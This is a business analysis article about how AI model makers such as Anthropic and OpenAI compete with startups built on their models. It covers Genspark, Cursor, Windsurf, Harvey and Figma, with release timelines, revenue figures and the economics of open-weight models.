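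Anthropic has access to each new model before anyone else. Zhu wants to bring "the Claude Code experience" to all white-collar workers, and Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic's Cowork, released in January 2026, was "basically Claude Code for non-coders". The overlap has grown since. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a PowerPoint add-in in February, then Claude Slides and Claude Docs in September, both available even on the free plan. Genspark had introduced AI Slides in April 2025, more than nine months before the PowerPoint add-in, which is a much longer lead than the few months Kuse got from its folders and Slack connection.

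Zhu doubts that any lead can be permanent. "Nobody really has a moat anymore," he said. "The moat is execution speed." He may be right about his market, but relying on speed is tiring because the company has to win again at every release. Wen Sang, Genspark's chief operating officer, described some more durable assets to Bronsdon (2026) in *Genspark's Bet*. Genspark pays for business data from suppliers such as PitchBook and S&P, and keeps a memory of each customer's emails, meetings and projects. Rivals can buy the same data. The memory looks more promising, but Sang also boasts that customers can load it from Notion or their sales software in one click, and another company could offer the same import feature.

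Amodei's "two or three months" matters here because it suggests how long a founder has before the next model changes the market again. Anthropic's release notes give these dates for 2026:

| Launch | Model | What Anthropic emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Better coding |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | Broad upgrade of the mid-sized model |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | Long coding tasks, sharper vision |
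| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Coding, reasoning, office work |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | A more powerful class of model, made safe for general use |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | Work as an agent |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Close to Fable 5 at half the price |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Coding and office work |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 40 per cent cheaper to run than Opus 5 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | Faster and cheaper than Opus 5.5 |
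| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | Cheapest and fastest small model |

Amodei was about right if he meant the Opus line, where releases in 2026 came six to ten weeks apart. Counting every model, Anthropic launched one every 24 days on average, and that excludes OpenAI, Google and everyone else. Not all of these launches made something possible for the first time, and Anthropic promoted four of the last five largely on price or speed. A lower price can also make a product viable, if customers would pay $3 for something that used to cost $4 to make, but it does the same for every company that had the same idea and the same problem.

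A new model can also become unavailable. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch and restored it on 1 July. A startup whose product worked only with Fable 5 would have had nothing to sell for 19 days.

### Whether to build on open-weight models

Kamath's idea of building on open-weight models to keep more of the revenue would be one way to end this dependence. He had seen good results from two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM-5.

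Amodei replied that many of these models, especially the Chinese ones, are distilled from the big American labs' models, meaning they are trained on those models' answers. He also said they are tuned to do well on public benchmarks, and that some had done much worse on a programming test that nobody had published in advance. More generally, he compared choosing a model to hiring a programmer. The best in the world and the 10,000th best are both very skilled, but employers know how much the difference is worth. He therefore thought price mattered little within a range, and called having the smartest model the only thing that matters in the long term.

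Developers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one API, seem to care a good deal about price. DeepSeek had just under 10 per cent of the tokens there in January 2026. Its share fell to 5 per cent in early spring, then rose to nearly 20 per cent by the start of June after it released its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share*. In a snapshot by Tunguz, open-weight models processed 69.1 per cent of the tokens that he could assign to either open-weight or closed models.

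But the open-weight models' share of spending is probably much smaller than their share of tokens. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the premium companies' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much. If that ratio held for all closed models, the open-weight models' 69 per cent of tokens would bring in only 7 to 18 per cent of the spending. The rest would go to the closed models, as Amodei would expect. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its figures don't include customers such as a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic.

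Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) finds that developers are replacing frontier models with cheaper open-weight ones for easier tasks. Traffic on OpenRouter has still grown, to about 250 trillion tokens a month, but the company's income per token has fallen by around 60 per cent because its fee is about 5 per cent of the price of tokens, which now cost less.

Large companies also watch what they spend on AI. Anthropic has moved enterprise customers to usage-based billing, so a company whose staff send Claude twice as much work can expect to pay a lot more. Over 2026, Anthropic gave administrators spending limits for groups of staff, control over which models people may use, cost reports, and, in November, a way to charge costs to particular clients or projects. Big companies want such controls for any large expense, so the controls don't show that customers are cutting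 back, but they do make it easy for managers to question the use of Opus for simple tasks such as tidying a spreadsheet. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, complained more angrily about AI spending on television in the summer. Semafor quotes his version of what customers tell him: "I am paying for tokens that create no value".

Model makers also compete on price. In July 2026, Meta began charging developers for a model for the first time, at about a quarter of what the leading companies charge, according to *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way to beat ChatGPT* (Bonggolto, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic, whose chief executive had said that price hardly matters, introduced Opus 5, announcing that it cost half as much as Fable 5.

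### What Genspark did about its slides

Genspark has now tested Kamath's suggestion on a large scale. On 11 September 2026 it released Gen-1 Slides, a model for making presentations, and made it the default in its standard mode. Genspark and Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models for others, built it from MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model. They gave M3 extra training on the whole job, from planning a deck to spotting a badly placed text box and fixing it. Making a deck is a longer version of the 20-step problem. Fireworks AI's *Gen-1 Slides* explains that a deck takes dozens of turns, over which small errors build up into broken layouts and abandoned files.

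Genspark's new slide-making model, post-trained from MiniMax M3, matches Opus 5 on Genspark's own evaluation. It costs about $0.44 a deck in model calls, compared with $4.16 for Opus 5, according to the Chinese news report *基于MiniMax M3后训练 Genspark推出PPT制作专用模型* (东方财富网, 2026). At Genspark's peak of 120,000 decks a day, Opus 5 would cost about $500,000 a day and the new model about $53,000.

Fireworks AI sells this kind of training and Genspark designed the test, so both had reason to like the result. Still, their figures from live use show the gap between open-weight and frontier models better than most benchmarks do. Users gave low ratings to 18 per cent of the decks made by the original M3, which is free to download, and to 3.6 per cent of those made by the retrained version. The retrained version matched Opus 5 on every measure.

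These numbers also make it possible to locate Amodei's "range", at least for slides. If the original M3 would also cost about $0.44 a deck, Opus 5 costs $3.72 more per deck and prevents about 14 bad decks in every hundred, or roughly $26 for each bad deck it prevents. Opus is clearly worth the extra money to a consultant who would lose half a day to a bad deck, but not to a student who can fix one in ten minutes. Retraining gave Genspark the better quality at the lower price, so it no longer had to choose between them.

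General comparisons are less useful. When the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, people shared the slogan that it beat GPT-5.5 at a sixth of the cost. The official results described in *How to Use GLM-5.2* compare it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had already launched Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. These results are also the maker's own benchmark scores, which Amodei told Kamath to distrust. The best open-weight models remain some months behind the frontier. That delay matters a great deal to a startup trying to do something for the first time, but very little if the startup's task became easy for models last year.

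Early in 2025, Genspark's Zhu could get his loop to work only on Claude. About a year and a half later, after some weeks of extra training, a model that anyone can download was running the loop for slides. Amodei is probably right that the newest abilities won't become a commodity while the best models keep improving. But any particular ability can become one, and that is what most customers of an established product are paying for.

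Kamath also hopes to keep the revenue. An open-weight model lowers the bill, and no supplier can suspend it or see what customers send. Semafor reports that some companies worry about this when they use the big labs. But a rival can also download MiniMax M3 and pass the savings on to its customers. Genspark's advantage is what it added, namely its records of how people work on slides and a system for scoring the quality of decks. It can apply that system to the next open-weight model too, and plans to use the same method for spreadsheets, documents and research. Several coding companies train their own models for similar reasons.

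The saving is already shrinking. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 eleven days after Gen-1 Slides came out. If the new model's 40 per cent reduction in running costs applies to slides, a deck made with it costs about $2.50, which is almost six times the cost of Genspark's, down from nine times.

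## Coding tools: Cursor and Claude Code

Code is the only field in which Amodei told Kamath outright that Anthropic competes, and he explained that its own staff write code. An engineer there can try a new model on her own work before any customer has it. If the model keeps editing the wrong file, she can change the tool that afternoon or talk directly to the people who train the model. A company that makes hospital software usually has to learn about such failures from the hospitals.

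On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei said code had grown faster than other uses of AI because programmers adopt new tools early and are socially and technically close to the people who build models. 祝 adds a less flattering explanation for Anthropic's entry, which is that a model maker can see from its API traffic which uses are growing, and that Cursor, a coding tool that ran on Claude, had already proved the demand. Both accounts can be true. Cursor was earning about $100 million a year by the time Anthropic released Claude Code, so nobody needed special insight to notice the market, though such insight may explain why Claude Code was good.

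### What the two products do

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing software. Anysphere built it from Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular editor, and added AI throughout. Suppose a shop's invoices come out wrong whenever a customer has two discounts. A programmer using Cursor in 2024 would open the file she suspected, ask the model about it, and read each proposed change before accepting it.

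Claude Code started in the terminal, a window where programmers type commands. According to 祝, the first version could search and read code, change files, run tests and submit the result to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A programmer can describe a faulty invoice in a sentence, and the model looks for the cause. She might read only the finished change.

Engineers call the software around a coding model a harness. It selects files to give the model, runs the commands the model generates, and returns any errors to it. Cursor and Claude Code are both harnesses, and they have become more alike. In a customer interview published by Anthropic, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, describes agents that work for long periods on their own remote computers and send back a video of what they tested. He credits new Claude models with making this possible, so the two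 companies were still promoting each other's products while competing.

### How the supplier overtook its customer

Cursor grew by using other companies' models. In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said solved 64 per cent of the tasks in an internal test of coding agents. 祝 writes that Cursor's success with Claude confirmed that the model could do this kind of work in practice. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025.

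| Date | Cursor's annualised revenue | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1 million | Anthropic has no coding product |
| October 2024 | $48 million | Cursor runs on Claude and other rented models |
| January 2025 | $100 million | Claude Code appears a month later |
| June 2025 | $500 million | Cursor changes its $20 plan |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 |
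| February 2026 | $2 billion | Claude Code reaches $2.5 billion |
| March 2026 | $2.7 billion | SpaceX gets its option a month later |
| May 2026 | $4 billion (estimate) | SpaceX exercises the option in June |

The figures for Cursor up to February 2026 come from *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months*, the March figure from The Information, and the May estimate from Sacra.

Claude Code passed Cursor in late 2025, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. The release of Opus 4.5 in November was a large part of the reason. Cursor had spent years making it pleasant to review lines of code, but when its staff tried the model over the holidays, they saw that programmers no longer had to review every line it wrote. They returned on 5 January to a company meeting with slides titled "War Time", as QOSHE's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026) recounts.

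Cursor turned towards agents and put more effort into its own coding model, Composer. Its own model would be cheaper to run than Claude, and no supplier could withdraw it.

### Losing money on each sale

By then the bill for rented models was a serious problem. Cursor's gross margin for the quarter to January 2026 was minus 23 per cent, meaning it spent $1.23 to serve each dollar of sales. Including free users, the margin was about minus 31 per cent. Annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in November to $2 billion in February, so sales for the quarter were probably around $300 million. On that basis, paying customers cost Cursor about $70 million more than they paid, and free users cost it another $25 million or so.

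The Information gives Cursor as an example of a startup that records part of its spending on AI models as marketing, which makes its gross margin look higher. Perplexity's accounting had a similar effect.

Cursor's $20 plan helps explain how the losses arose. Until mid-2025, it allowed 500 requests a month. Cursor then replaced the allowance with $20 worth of model use at API prices, which Simplify puts at roughly 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, or about nine cents each. At that price, a subscriber who had used all 500 requests on Sonnet 4 would have received about $44 worth of Claude for $20. Lighter users would have offset some of this, and Cursor may have paid less than the list price. But giving the heaviest users a discount of more than half would have made it much easier to double sales every three months.

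Charging the real cost annoyed subscribers, some of whom ran through their new allowance after a few prompts and got unexpected bills. Truell apologised for the poor communication and offered refunds for surprise charges incurred between 16 June and 4 July 2025.

Cursor could carry on because investors had given it plenty of money. Newcomer had reported earlier that its margins were negative, but that it had around $1 billion in cash and only about 150 employees. Investors valued the company at $29.3 billion in late 2025. According to devtake's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, in April 2026 Cursor was discussing a new round at a valuation of more than $50 billion and forecasting annualised revenue of over $6 billion by the end of the year.

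Those investors were betting that customers would stay while the cost of serving them fell. In an invented example, Cursor spends $1.23 on models for each dollar of sales, then moves half of the work to its own model, which costs a third as much. Its model spending falls to 82 cents per dollar of sales, and its margin rises from minus 23 per cent to plus 18 per cent without a change in price.

Sacra reports that Cursor had reached a slightly positive margin by April 2026, and credits Composer and the routing of more requests to cheaper models. According to devtake, Cursor made money on sales to large companies but still lost money on individual developers. Large companies now bring in about 60 per cent of revenue, and many of their staff presumably use the tool less than a keen individual subscriber would. Cursor couldn't simply have waited for its suppliers to get cheaper, because OpenAI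 and Anthropic were mostly holding their prices steady, as Palazzolo notes in *The Power of Defaults*.

A slightly positive margin still leaves little to spend. At 5 per cent, $4 billion of revenue would leave $200 million for staff, sales and training Composer. An ordinary software company with a 75 per cent margin would have $3 billion left from the same revenue.

### SpaceX takes up its option

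Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, had recently merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and was behind in coding tools. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reports that on 21 April 2026 SpaceX announced a deal giving it the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year, or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. The New York Times first reported an agreed purchase for $50 billion, then changed its story to match SpaceX's account, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

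SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, days after its shares began trading, and agreed to pay entirely in stock (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The merger took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

The deal gives Cursor computing power. In a statement quoted in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026), Cursor said it looked forward to using the world's largest fleet of AI chips to build models that are stronger and "more economical to run". SpaceX gets a direct route to programmers, many of whom already use its Grok 4.6 inside Cursor.

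SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Cursor among the causes. Cursor can't have been the main one, because at its estimated May revenue rate it would have contributed only about half a billion dollars in the seven weeks that SpaceX owned it. SpaceX also earns money by leasing out computing capacity, including to Anthropic.

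### When the supplier says no

In June 2025 Anthropic gave another code editor, Windsurf, less than a week's notice before removing nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3.x models. According to Windsurf's account in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), it had been willing to pay for the capacity and couldn't find enough elsewhere in time. Windsurf removed the models for free users unless they supplied their own Anthropic API key, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to encourage people to switch.

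Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the expected purchase as the main reason, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Anthropic spokesman Steve Mnich told TechCrunch that the company was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships", The American Bazaar reported.

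Windsurf objected that Anthropic's conduct could harm many other companies too. After OpenAI's purchase fell through, the coding company Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic is unlikely to have solved its computing shortage in six weeks, so who was buying Windsurf probably mattered more. Windsurf lost its most important model because of OpenAI's planned purchase, even though it had done nothing wrong as a customer.

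In 2026 Anthropic restricted a cheaper way of using Claude. Its subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a usage allowance, which some had been using through other companies' harnesses, such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run all day. From 4 April they had to pay extra for this, although a subscription "still covers all Claude products, including Claude Code", according to the notice reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit and discounts on the extra usage. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise as much as fiftyfold.

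Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said that Anthropic lacked the capacity. Flat fees suit people, who take breaks, but The Decoder (2026) calls them incompatible with agents that run nonstop. Cherny also gave a technical reason. An agent sends the model much the same text at every step, and Anthropic saves a lot of computing if it can reuse its earlier work on that text. Claude Code is designed to allow this, but many outside tools weren't, and Cherny had written some fixes for OpenClaw himself.

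OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had sent legal demands to OpenCode, a rival coding tool, which then removed its Claude login. A timeline in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* records that 540 people gave the change a thumbs-down and 18 a thumbs-up. OpenAI had already begun letting subscribers to its coding agent, Codex, use their plans in OpenCode and similar tools.

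Anthropic did have a shortage of capacity. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* reports that Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. But Anthropic could have limited heavy use in every tool, including its own, or kept subscriptions open to any harness that reused text efficiently. Instead it chose a rule based on who made the tool, so a programmer can run Claude on a flat fee in Claude Code but must pay by usage in a competitor's product. The rule gave Anthropic control over both its costs and how people use its models, which Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) describes as goals of AI labs.

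After SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. It proposed a shutoff on 12 November and said it would not provide future models such as Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that Musk's companies have broken its contracts before, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and promised the longest notice the contract allowed. According to a Wired report relayed by Simplify, Cursor was one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion of annualised revenue from it.

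IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) gives a practical reason for OpenAI's distrust. Cursor collects a huge number of model answers to real programming problems, and a company that owns both Cursor and Grok could use them to train Grok. Nobody has accused Cursor of doing this. IDC also notes that the withdrawal helps Codex, and that Cursor's users can still reach OpenAI's models with their own API keys.

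Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after the sale to SpaceX, which makes a rival model. By Kaplan's reasoning about Windsurf, it should have stopped too. In January it had even banned xAI's developers from using Claude, which they had been doing through Cursor. IDC suspects Anthropic continued because it rents computing power from SpaceX and badly needs it. If so, Cursor's access to Claude now depends partly on SpaceX's data centres, a form of protection that few startups could arrange.

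### Did Claude Code kill anyone?

At a venture capital event in Massachusetts in mid-2026, someone asked Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, why companies should trust Anthropic not to steal their business. He called it a fair question. "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," he said, according to Semafor, adding that Anthropic wasn't trying to replace markets.

Cursor's revenue figures support his view. A year after Claude Code's launch, Cursor's revenue was about twenty times what it had been just before the launch. It then doubled by May, when Opus 4.5 had been available in Claude Code for half a year.

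But Claude Code overtook Cursor. It didn't exist in January 2025, and by February 2026 Cursor had about 44 per cent of the two products' combined revenue. Cursor also spent some of its revenue on Claude, so Anthropic earned money from both products. Claude Code has probably moved further ahead since. Coding is one of Anthropic's main businesses, and according to *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (Drecksler, 2026), the company's total annualised revenue grew about fivefold in five months, to nearly $50 billion in June.

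Mohiuddin left out GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant and the best known of the early ones. Drecksler, who summarises reporting by The Information, writes that Claude Code has overtaken Copilot as well.

Replit is a weaker example for either side. Semafor agrees that it has flourished but gives no figures. Replit appeals to people who want to describe an application and have it built. Many of them would never open a terminal, so Replit was less exposed to Claude Code. It also gets early access to Anthropic's models. Its success therefore doesn't necessarily show that a direct competitor of Claude Code is safe.

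Mohiuddin was also speaking after Cursor had given SpaceX the right to buy it. Cursor survived competition from Claude Code but had to respond urgently, including by developing its own model. Training such models takes computing power on a scale that SpaceX could offer. Mohiuddin's answer may be less reassuring to founders with less money, since Cursor had about $1 billion in the bank when its margins were negative.

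### What the $60 billion bought

Cursor doesn't fit Amodei's description of a product with a little prompting and a little interface. In a 2025 statement making the general case for such editors, Windsurf conceded that it's "not hard to build a model wrapper", then listed what its engineers had added, including an understanding of a customer's existing code, tools for previewing and reviewing changes, and the security approvals that large organisations require. By 2026, more than 50,000 engineering teams were using Cursor, and its customers included nearly 70 per cent of the Fortune 1000, America's largest companies by revenue, according to Sacra.

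Still, Cursor had two of a thin wrapper's weaknesses. It depended on a few suppliers, and for a long time it paid them more than it earned. Opus 4.5 then made part of Cursor's work less valuable. An editor that helps people check each line of code is a substantial product while models need checking, but it becomes a much thinner one when they don't, even if it keeps all its features.

The $60 billion SpaceX paid for Cursor would be a lot for a company without a moat. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) was sceptical and calculated the price as 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion. That multiple depends heavily on the month because revenue was growing so fast, and Sacra's estimate for May would lower it to 15. SpaceX paid in its own shares, at a time when its rumoured market value was $2 trillion and PitchBook considered its core operations worth about $1.5 trillion. If the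 shares were that overpriced, SpaceX gave up only about $45 billion of value for Cursor.

The price also reflects that SpaceX had Grok and a great many chips, but few programmers using them. Buying Cursor could make sense for SpaceX even if Cursor would have struggled alone. But financial investors with no model to promote were ready to value Cursor at more than $50 billion, presumably because they thought it could keep its customers and improve its margin.

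Alex Baker, who leads technology deals at the accounting firm PwC, sees such purchases as a sign that moats are shrinking. In a sponsored article published by The Information, he argues that training a specialised model no longer sets a startup apart, and that its real protection is the software that coordinates work within an industry. Composer fits this view quite well, because the cheaper model helped Cursor stop losing money on sales but doesn't stop customers from leaving.

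OpenAI's withdrawal is a better test of Cursor's moat than the price. Cursor attracted teams partly because they could switch between Claude, GPT and other models in one place. Teams that want OpenAI's latest models now have a reason to move to Codex. If most of them stay with Cursor and use Claude, Grok or Composer instead, they value its software and the trouble it saves them. If they leave, much of what they were paying for was OpenAI's models.

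## Legal and design software: Harvey, Figma and a supplier that competes

Kamath said his friends at Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, didn't know whether it would be "an easy fix for OpenAI to do what they're doing", according to The Singju Post's transcript. Amodei's reply didn't mention law.

Anthropic was already in that market, having added a legal plug-in to Cowork on 30 January 2026. A plug-in of this kind is mostly written instructions and connections to other software that prepare Claude for a particular type of work. If a startup had sold it, Amodei might well have described it as prompting Claude "a little bit". Investors reacted to the plug-in in early February, about two weeks before the conversation in Bangalore, by selling technology shares, which lost roughly $285 billion in value.

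Share prices fell far more than one plug-in's potential earnings could explain. Investors were guessing what Anthropic would do next and which companies it would affect. Harvey's own backers, who had valued it at $8 billion in December, guessed differently and invested another $200 million at an $11 billion valuation on 25 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026).

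### What Harvey adds to a model

Harvey began as something close to a thin wrapper. In 2022 Winston Weinberg, a first-year associate at the law firm O'Melveny, and Gabe Pereyra, a former research scientist at Meta and DeepMind, used GPT-3 to build a chatbot that answered legal questions from Reddit. They emailed it to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), which backed their seed round and gave them early access to GPT-4, according to This Week in Startups. Kamath's friends were therefore worried about one of their own investors.

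The product now does much more. Suppose a law firm's client wants to buy a haulage company that has 900 contracts, and needs to know which ones the other side could cancel after the sale. A junior lawyer could paste the contracts into ChatGPT one at a time. In Harvey, she can load them all into a store called Vault and use a saved Workflow to ask the same question about each. A Playbook holds the firm's rules, such as which cancellation terms it accepts and which need a partner's attention. SiliconANGLE's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026) reports that users can store up to 100,000 documents.

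Harvey's software picks a model for each part of the job, finds the right documents and checks citations, because a model can invent a court case and a lawyer who cites it before a judge is in trouble. The law firm also has to keep its clients' secrets from each other. If it advises one of the haulage company's rivals on another matter, the lawyers on that matter must not be able to search these contracts. The firm also needs a record of what the model produced and which lawyer reviewed it, in case the client later asks who approved an answer.

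Harvey has also added Shared Spaces, where a law firm's client can log in as a guest and see only the work the firm chooses to show, according to LegalTechTalk. Harvey employs lawyers from large firms and company legal departments, who tell its engineers which sections a given document needs.

None of these parts is hard to invent, and a well-funded competitor could build most of them in a year. Persuading several thousand cautious organisations to put their clients' documents into the result takes longer. In *Harvey's strategic evolution*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe Harvey's product and its ambitions for growth as a set of widening circles. The assistant is at the centre, and in the outermost circle Harvey sets the terms on which a whole network of firms and clients works together.

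### The part that OpenAI could do easily

Harvey once thought its advantage over competitors was a better model, specially trained for legal work. But by mid-2025 general-purpose models were outperforming it on Harvey's own test of big-firm legal tasks, and Harvey scrapped the model. Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* concludes that the advantage moved from owning the best legal model to owning the legal workflow.

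Part of the answer to Kamath's friends was available before he asked the question. OpenAI could match the legal reasoning just by improving its general model. Harvey could then rent the new models and drop its own. It lost whatever the custom model had cost but kept its customers.

A year later Harvey trained another model, Tenet, released in 2026. It is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tenet can be useful without beating the frontier models, so it need not repeat the earlier mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*, reports that Harvey sends each task to the cheapest model that can handle it well. Under that rule, a cheap model that sorts contracts reliably would be useful even if Claude or GPT wrote better legal arguments.

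Harvey has a pressing reason to care about cost. Its president said in mid-2026 that the platform was processing fourteen times as many tokens as six months earlier, according to Semafor. Revenue only doubled between March and September. If the two periods are roughly comparable, Harvey now uses about seven times as many tokens for each dollar it earns. If models took 10 cents of each dollar at the start, they would now take 70 cents at unchanged prices, and Harvey would need its average price per token to fall by 86 per cent to keep the share at 10 cents. Cheaper models and better routing can deliver much of that reduction, but a per-lawyer price doesn't rise automatically when agents start to read ten times as much.

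### Claude for Legal, and Harvey's figures since

Anthropic followed its first plug-in with a fuller set, Claude for Legal, in May 2026. According to Hassid's *Claude for Legal* (2026), the plug-ins come with an ordinary Claude subscription at $20 or $100 a month. The contract plug-in reads an agreement, rates non-disclosure agreements green, yellow or red, and drafts changes to request. Its setup includes a "Non-lawyer" option.

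That option would put the hypothetical lease service for shopkeepers out of business. The service also charged $20 a month, and for the same price a shopkeeper now gets lease-checking and everything else Claude does. Harvey, by contrast, has more than 3,000 customers, who pay a total of about $400 million a year, or about $133,000 each on average. That would buy about 550 of the $20 subscriptions for a year, so a firm with 50 lawyers has reason to compare prices. But the subscriptions don't include barriers between clients' information, or anyone to call when the system gives two partners different answers.

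| Date | Harvey's annual recurring revenue | Customers | Valuation | Model makers in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | Over 330 | $5 billion | |
| March 2026 | About $200 million | 1,300 | $11 billion | Anthropic's plug-in appeared on 30 January |
| August 2026 | $350 million | | $15.5 billion (in talks) | Claude for Legal appeared in May |
| 9 September 2026 | Over $400 million | Over 3,000 | $15.5 billion | OpenAI's launch is eight days away |

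*Harvey raises $300M in funding for its legal AI assistant* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) gives the 2025 figures, and *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives the August ones. Stanciuc gives the number of customers in March, and the March revenue follows from the report that revenue roughly doubled by September. Weinberg says in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) that Harvey's customers include 80 per cent of America's hundred largest law firms and a fifth of the Fortune 500.

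Harvey kept growing despite Claude for Legal. Revenue rose by about three-quarters between March and August, and the number of customers more than doubled in six months. Average revenue per customer fell from roughly $154,000 to $133,000, which suggests that the newer customers are smaller. Smaller firms are also the most likely to find a $20 plug-in good enough, so Harvey is expanding towards the part of the market where Anthropic is strongest.

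Stanciuc argues that law firms are unlikely to go on paying for software they don't use. That is reasonable, but growth mostly measures new sales. A firm that signed an annual contract in March, before Claude for Legal existed, doesn't have to decide whether to renew until the following spring. Harvey's retention in the first half of 2027 will be a better measure of its moat than a doubling of customers in the summer of 2026.

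Spellbook, which sells contract review, faced more direct competition from Anthropic than Harvey did because Anthropic's plug-in does much the same job. After Claude for Legal came out, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cites. OpenAI also had a legal product by then.

### OpenAI and Microsoft arrive

OpenAI's legal product came out on 17 September, eight days after Harvey published its figures. Kamath's friends had been worried about OpenAI in particular, so the figures are too early to show whether their fear was justified. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a version of GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. It connects to legal data, lets a firm build workflows around its own expertise, and has controls for confidential client work. Harvey adds much the same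 things to a model.

OpenAI also named Harvey as a company that would build on the new product. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the product for legal software providers as well as law firms. OpenAI also announced 26 ChatGPT plug-ins from legal technology companies. *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the announcement named only four of these companies: Harvey, its competitor Legora, iManage and Thomson Reuters.

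Harvey is therefore OpenAI's customer, competitor and partner, and OpenAI's fund is still among its investors. The plug-in may be the riskiest part of this relationship for Harvey. It lets Harvey reach people who already have ChatGPT open, but OpenAI decides what they see by default. A lawyer who calls up Harvey from inside ChatGPT sees ChatGPT first, and can notice which questions ChatGPT answers well enough without Harvey.

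Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October, with more than 20 legal skills for reviewing contracts, drafting and tracking obligations. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to build a legal product in five months. Microsoft's legal department is a Harvey customer. If the department moves to Copilot, Harvey will lose a well-known customer, though a company's choice of its own software is weak evidence about which product is better.

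### Claude Design and Figma

Figma makes software that many designers use to draw the screens of websites and apps. It had worked closely with Anthropic to put Claude into its products, and Anthropic's Mike Krieger sat on its board until he resigned on 14 April 2026. *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board* notes that The Information reported the same day that Anthropic's next model would include design tools that could compete with Figma's main product.

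Anthropic released Claude Design three days later. It turns a description, an image, a document or existing code into prototypes, slides and mock-ups of screens. A product manager can describe a new checkout page and have a mock-up within hours, where she might once have waited for a designer to draw it in Figma. Anthropic called it a research preview, made it available to paying subscribers, and left it off by default for large organisations.

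Figma had expected to take part in the launch. It dropped out after learning that the tool would rival its own product, according to Drecksler's summary of The Information's reporting. So Anthropic did give Figma some warning, but only after Figma had agreed to help promote the tool.

Figma's shares fell that afternoon from about $20.32 to $18.84, according to *A side product, a 7% drop*, which cut around $700 million from the value of a company worth around $10 billion. Adobe, which sells a much wider range of design software, lost one or two per cent. As with the legal plug-in, investors reacted to the threat before any customers had time to leave. Claude Design could hurt Figma even if no designers switched, because companies also pay for people who only look at designs, comment on them or make the occasional rough sketch, and those people could do most of that in Claude.

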